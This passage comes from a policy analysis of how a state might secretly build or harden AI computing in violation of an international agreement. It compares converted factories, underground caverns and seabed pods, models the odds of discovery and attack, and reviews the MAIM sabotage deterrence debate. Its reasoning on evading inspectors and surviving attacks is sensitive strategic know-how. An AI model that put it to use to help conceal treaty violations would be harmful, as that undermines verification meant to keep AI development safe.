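If an existing model could do much of the work of AI researchers, the hidden project could also speed up its research by running thousands of copies to look for more efficient methods, although testing those methods would still take computing power. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should stop before anyone trains such a model, because they would otherwise have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. If an agreement started later, a cheating state would have better models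 to run, which could make its old chips considerably more useful.

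## When does going underground beat other ways to hide or protect computing?

Instead of digging, a state could put its chips in an existing building above ground. Teague and colleagues briefly compare the alternatives at the end of their study of underwater data centers. They judge that a disguised industrial building presents the lowest barrier, and they think an underground site would be much easier to maintain than one on the seabed. They give no build times or costs for the two kinds of site on land, but other figures support their ranking on speed and repairs. However, a factory roof provides almost no protection from attack.

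### An ordinary industrial building

The best-known fast conversion is Colossus, the first large cluster built by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In 2024, xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. xAI and Nvidia say the work took 122 days. On the most generous power estimate, the example site could run the same number of chips, but it would take about twelve times as long to build.

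The 122 days are the companies' own count and may leave out earlier planning and orders. The pace is believable, though, because Colossus 2 also started from an existing building and had its first 239 MW of IT power in under eight months. Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable range for a company that has the money and chips and doesn't need to hide anything, but a secret project would probably take longer.

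Chips become only slightly outdated in that time. Epoch AI estimates that computing per watt improves by roughly 40% each year, so the newest chips would provide only 12 to 25% more computing per watt than ones bought on the first day. Replacing chips later is also simple, because trucks can drive up to the building.

Teague and colleagues give similar reasons for their ranking. Deliveries and staff attract little notice at an industrial site, and converting one involves far less visible construction than laying cables and lowering equipment into the sea. The building would still need a lot of electricity and cooling, but high power use doesn't prove that a site runs AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Smelters and paper mills also draw steady power. Inspectors would also need evidence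 such as sales records or a witness.

### A site on the seabed

An underwater data center is a set of sealed pods that a barge lowers to the seabed. A cable connects them to the shore, and seawater carries away the heat. Microsoft's Project Natick kept a pod with 864 servers about 36 metres down off Orkney, Scotland, from June 2018 to July 2020. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, roughly an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft credited the dry nitrogen inside the pod and the absence of staff who might knock a cable loose. None of the servers had GPUs, so the result is weak evidence about AI chips.

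The Natick pod drew 240 kW, so the example site would need more than 400 of them to reach 100 MW. Teague and colleagues assume that a future pod could use 2 MW, which is more than outsiders have verified for any underwater pod. The site would still need 50 pods of that size. A Chinese project off Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026, but it is only partly submerged.

Teague and colleagues find that power and cooling are manageable at this scale. Repairs are the main problem, because nobody can replace a dead chip or reseat a loose network plug until a ship raises the pod. On land, staff can finish a full repair within hours. A state could install spare chips and network links to work around failures, but Teague and colleagues still expect a severe delay to the training schedule. Microsoft ended Natick in 2024, and many observers blamed the difficulty of servicing and upgrading sealed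 hardware. The project's leader had earlier dismissed that concern.

Upgrading chips has the same problem. New chips come out every 12 to 18 months, while pods are meant to stay sealed for three to five years, so a pod would miss two to five generations. If computing per watt improves by 40% a year, the newest chips would be 2.7 times as efficient as the pod's after three years and 5.4 times after five. The usual complaint about tunnels, that their chips will be obsolete, therefore applies more to sealed pods than to caverns, whose owners can wait to buy chips until the site is built. Subsea Cloud, an American company, says it can retrieve its lighter pods in 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has demonstrated this at scale.

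Water also gives poor protection. The 2022 explosions that damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines showed that saboteurs can reach large equipment on the seabed and that it is hard to prove who did it. An attacker might not need to touch the pods, since cutting the cable would shut them down.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would put computing on the seabed only if it cared more about concealment than about cost or performance. Even then, others would probably notice the project during construction or maintenance. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-size submarines, which takes similar skills to building the seabed computing pods, and the world has about 60 ships that can lay submarine cables.

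| | New cavern | Converted factory | Seabed pods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build time for about 100 MW | Two to four years | Four to eight months | Unknown, since nobody has built one near this size |
| Chip refresh | At any time, through the tunnels | At any time, by truck | After raising the pods |
| Repairs | By staff on site | By staff on site | After raising the pods |
| Protection from attack | Strong for the computers, weaker for outside power and cooling | Very little | Hard to see, but easy to damage |

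Converting a dry mine would narrow the gap between the first two columns, at one to two years in good cases.

### What a long build adds to the risk of discovery

A slow project gives other governments more time to find it. If the chance of discovery is the same every year, the chance over the whole period is

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p)^T

where p is the chance in one year and T is the number of years. Nobody knows the real value of p, so the table uses three illustrative ones.

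| Time | p = 5% | p = 15% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 days | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| 1 year | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 years | 10% | 28% | 51% |
| 4 years | 19% | 48% | 76% |
| 5 years | 23% | 56% | 83% |

The site also has to stay hidden while it runs. If the chance of being found is 15% a year, a cavern that takes four years to build and then runs for one has a 56% chance of being found, compared with about 19% for a factory conversion that takes 122 days and runs for a year.

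Real risks change from year to year. Teague and colleagues expect satellites to be most useful against an underwater site while ships are laying cables or raising pods. They think that sites on land may be easier to find once they are running. When the yearly risk changes, the formula becomes

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_T)

Suppose the risk of detection is only 5% in each of three years of digging, because the tunnels could be for anything. It is 30% in the next year, when transformers and computers arrive, and 15% in the first year of operation. The total risk is then 49%, compared with 40% without the digging, so most of it would come from work that any kind of site needs. If the digging itself aroused suspicion, those three years would add far more to the total.

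Other governments' search effort would also change. If tracking every new chip let the parties limit their search to the start of the agreement, a cavern under construction at that time would face its highest risk of discovery early, and one that escaped the first search might be fairly safe. But more people learn about the site during a long build, and any of them could talk years later.

If the annual chance of discovery, p, is equally likely to be 5% or 25%, the chance of discovery over five years is 49%. It would be 56% if p were known to be 15%, the average of the two. The chance is lower when p is uncertain because a project that survives its first years is more likely to be one that is hard to find, so its later risk is below the average.

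Finding a tunnel doesn't prove a violation, and a mistaken accusation can also do harm. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and assume it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. Arnold worries that such errors could trigger an unnecessary attack. A government digging an ordinary military shelter could face the same danger.

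### Rivals that threaten to sabotage AI projects

The case for building underground depends on how likely an attack is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that governments should expect attacks. It argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state. Its rivals couldn't trust it to hold back, so they would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded. They also have the means, because a large AI project depends on huge data centers and is vulnerable to cyberattack, covert sabotage and, as a last resort, missiles. If every government understands this, none will make an open bid for superintelligence.

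The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a rival disables the project in advance. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

MAIM works only if AI projects remain vulnerable, which hardened sites are designed to prevent. In response, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that a buried data center takes three to five times as long to build as one on the surface, and they expect it to cost far more. They add that it would be hard to refit and that rivals could sabotage it during construction. They would also like states to agree not to fortify their sites.

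The estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long looks high for a 100 MW site. An ordinary surface build takes 18 to 24 months, so the estimate implies 4.5 to 10 years, while the finished caverns suggest two to four years. The ratio fits better for a rushed project such as Colossus 2, whose first eight months would become 24 to 40 months, within the range for a cavern. The claim about cost is right for construction alone in the more expensive cases, but hardening adds only 4 to 53% to the total cost once the computers are included.

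Hendrycks and Khoja argue that advanced AI data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily. This is a good argument for a 1,000 MW data center, where digging alone could take the crews at a single site more than a decade. It is weaker at 100 MW, because crews have already dug caverns as large as a data center of that size would need.

They also argue that hardening takes time and money that a racing state needs for research. In their view, a state that hardened its sites and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions and justify stronger measures. A covert site doesn't send that signal until someone finds it, and then the rival learns about the broken agreement and the preparations for an attack at the same time.

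### What the critics say about buried sites

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that threats of sabotage are reliable enough to deter anyone. A rival might never see a concealed underground project, and an attack on a hardened one might fail. The owner could also rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training elsewhere. They suggest that the United States could harden its AI development so that attacking it no longer seemed worthwhile, a strategy known as deterrence by denial.

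A commenter defending the paper replied that all large AI projects are vulnerable today, and that states should try to keep them vulnerable even as some become harder to attack. States that value this shared vulnerability might agree to keep their computing in a few large, visible places.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney reviews the wider debate and splits the argument into three steps. China would have to expect American superintelligence to disempower it (about 70% likely), China would have to delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage (about 60%), and the United States would have to back down (about 60%). Delaney's estimates multiply to roughly 25%. He lists hardened underground data centers as a reason the last step might fail, but notes that hardening takes time and money, which could let a rival catch up.

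Successful hardening could make the remaining threats more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A rival facing a well-protected cavern would have fewer ways to slow the project without starting a war.

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI sector more resilient, with infrastructure that is harder to disrupt, to deter conflict and avoid interruptions to its progress. This is nearly the opposite of preserving the infrastructure's vulnerability. The proposal draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It would give a government a reason to protect computing that it had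 openly declared.

### What rock protects against

Delaney ranks possible attacks from cyberattacks, which he considers the most likely, up to nuclear explosions. The table adds drones to his list and gives a rough judgement of how well rock protects against each.

| Attack | Does rock help? | Alternatives to rock |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No | Isolated networks and stricter security |
| Covert damage to cables or the grid connection | Only to equipment inside | Guards, spare lines, generators |
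| Assassination of researchers | Very little | Bodyguards and secrecy about staff |
| Drones | Yes | Reinforced roofs and short-range air defence |
| Conventional missiles | Yes, if the entrances, power and cooling survive | Air defence or several separate sites |
| Nuclear strike on the site | Sometimes, depending on depth and accuracy | None |
| Nuclear explosion high above the country | Some, but openings and cables still need shielding | Metal shielding in an ordinary building |

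Most of these attacks have cheaper countermeasures than a cavern. Rock is hardest to replace as protection against repeated missile strikes, because air defences can miss and an ordinary building may not survive one hit. This protection matters most when the owner can't replace the computers. Wildeford and Delaney's point about rebuilding depends on more chips being available, but under an agreement that tracks every chip, a state that lost its hidden stockpile might never get another.

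A nuclear-armed state can also protect a site by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore hesitate to attack even an unprotected American data center. Such a threat is harder to use for a covert site, because making it would reveal that the site exists.

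In May 2026, Miller reported that recent drone strikes on several facilities of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had led the industry to discuss how to protect sites in conflict zones. The strikes are evidence that ordinary data centers can become targets, but little evidence that deep caverns are needed. Drones usually carry much smaller warheads than large missiles, so stronger roofs and better air defence might be enough. A cloud company can also move some of its customers' work to other sites, which isn't an option for a government with only one hidden cluster.

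### Attack during construction

A cavern gives full protection only once it is finished. Until then, the entrances are open, and machines and building materials may be standing outside. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right that this gives rivals an opportunity, especially when construction takes several years. But an early attack might achieve little if the state buys its chips last, because it would destroy no computers and crews could clear the rubble and continue. The attack would mainly delay the project, unless the state gave up or the attacker was prepared to strike again.

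Whether a cavern is safer overall depends on how long the site has to run. A rough formula for the chance of losing it to an attack is

chance of loss = A × (B + R × (1 − S))

B is the chance that a rival finds the site during construction, and R is the chance that it first finds the site during operation. A is the chance that the rival attacks a site it has found, and S is the chance that the finished site survives an attack. The table assumes a 15% chance of discovery each year and a 50% chance that discovery leads to an attack. It also assumes that a finished cavern survives 80% of attacks and that a factory survives none. Any attack during construction ends the project, which is a pessimistic assumption for the cavern.

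| Years of operation | Factory, built in 122 days | Cavern, built in two years | Cavern, built in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 17% | 26% |
| 10 | 41% | 20% | 28% |

For a single year of computing, the factory is safer because rivals have little time to find it. The cavern becomes the better choice once it has run for about as long as it took to build, which is a little over two years in the fast case and a little over four in the slow one. A state that needs one forbidden training run would therefore usually do better with a factory, while a state that expects to run its cluster through a long halt has more reason to build a cavern.

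These results depend on the assumptions. If rivals were much more likely to notice a factory than a cavern, the cavern would reach break-even sooner. If they responded to discovery by imposing sanctions or leaving the agreement, the rock overhead would make no difference.

A declared site is easier to judge because its owner isn't trying to avoid discovery. Other governments may have no reason to attack it while the agreement holds, so the years of construction are less dangerous. The owner can also run the computers at an unprotected surface site and move some of them underground when the cavern is ready.
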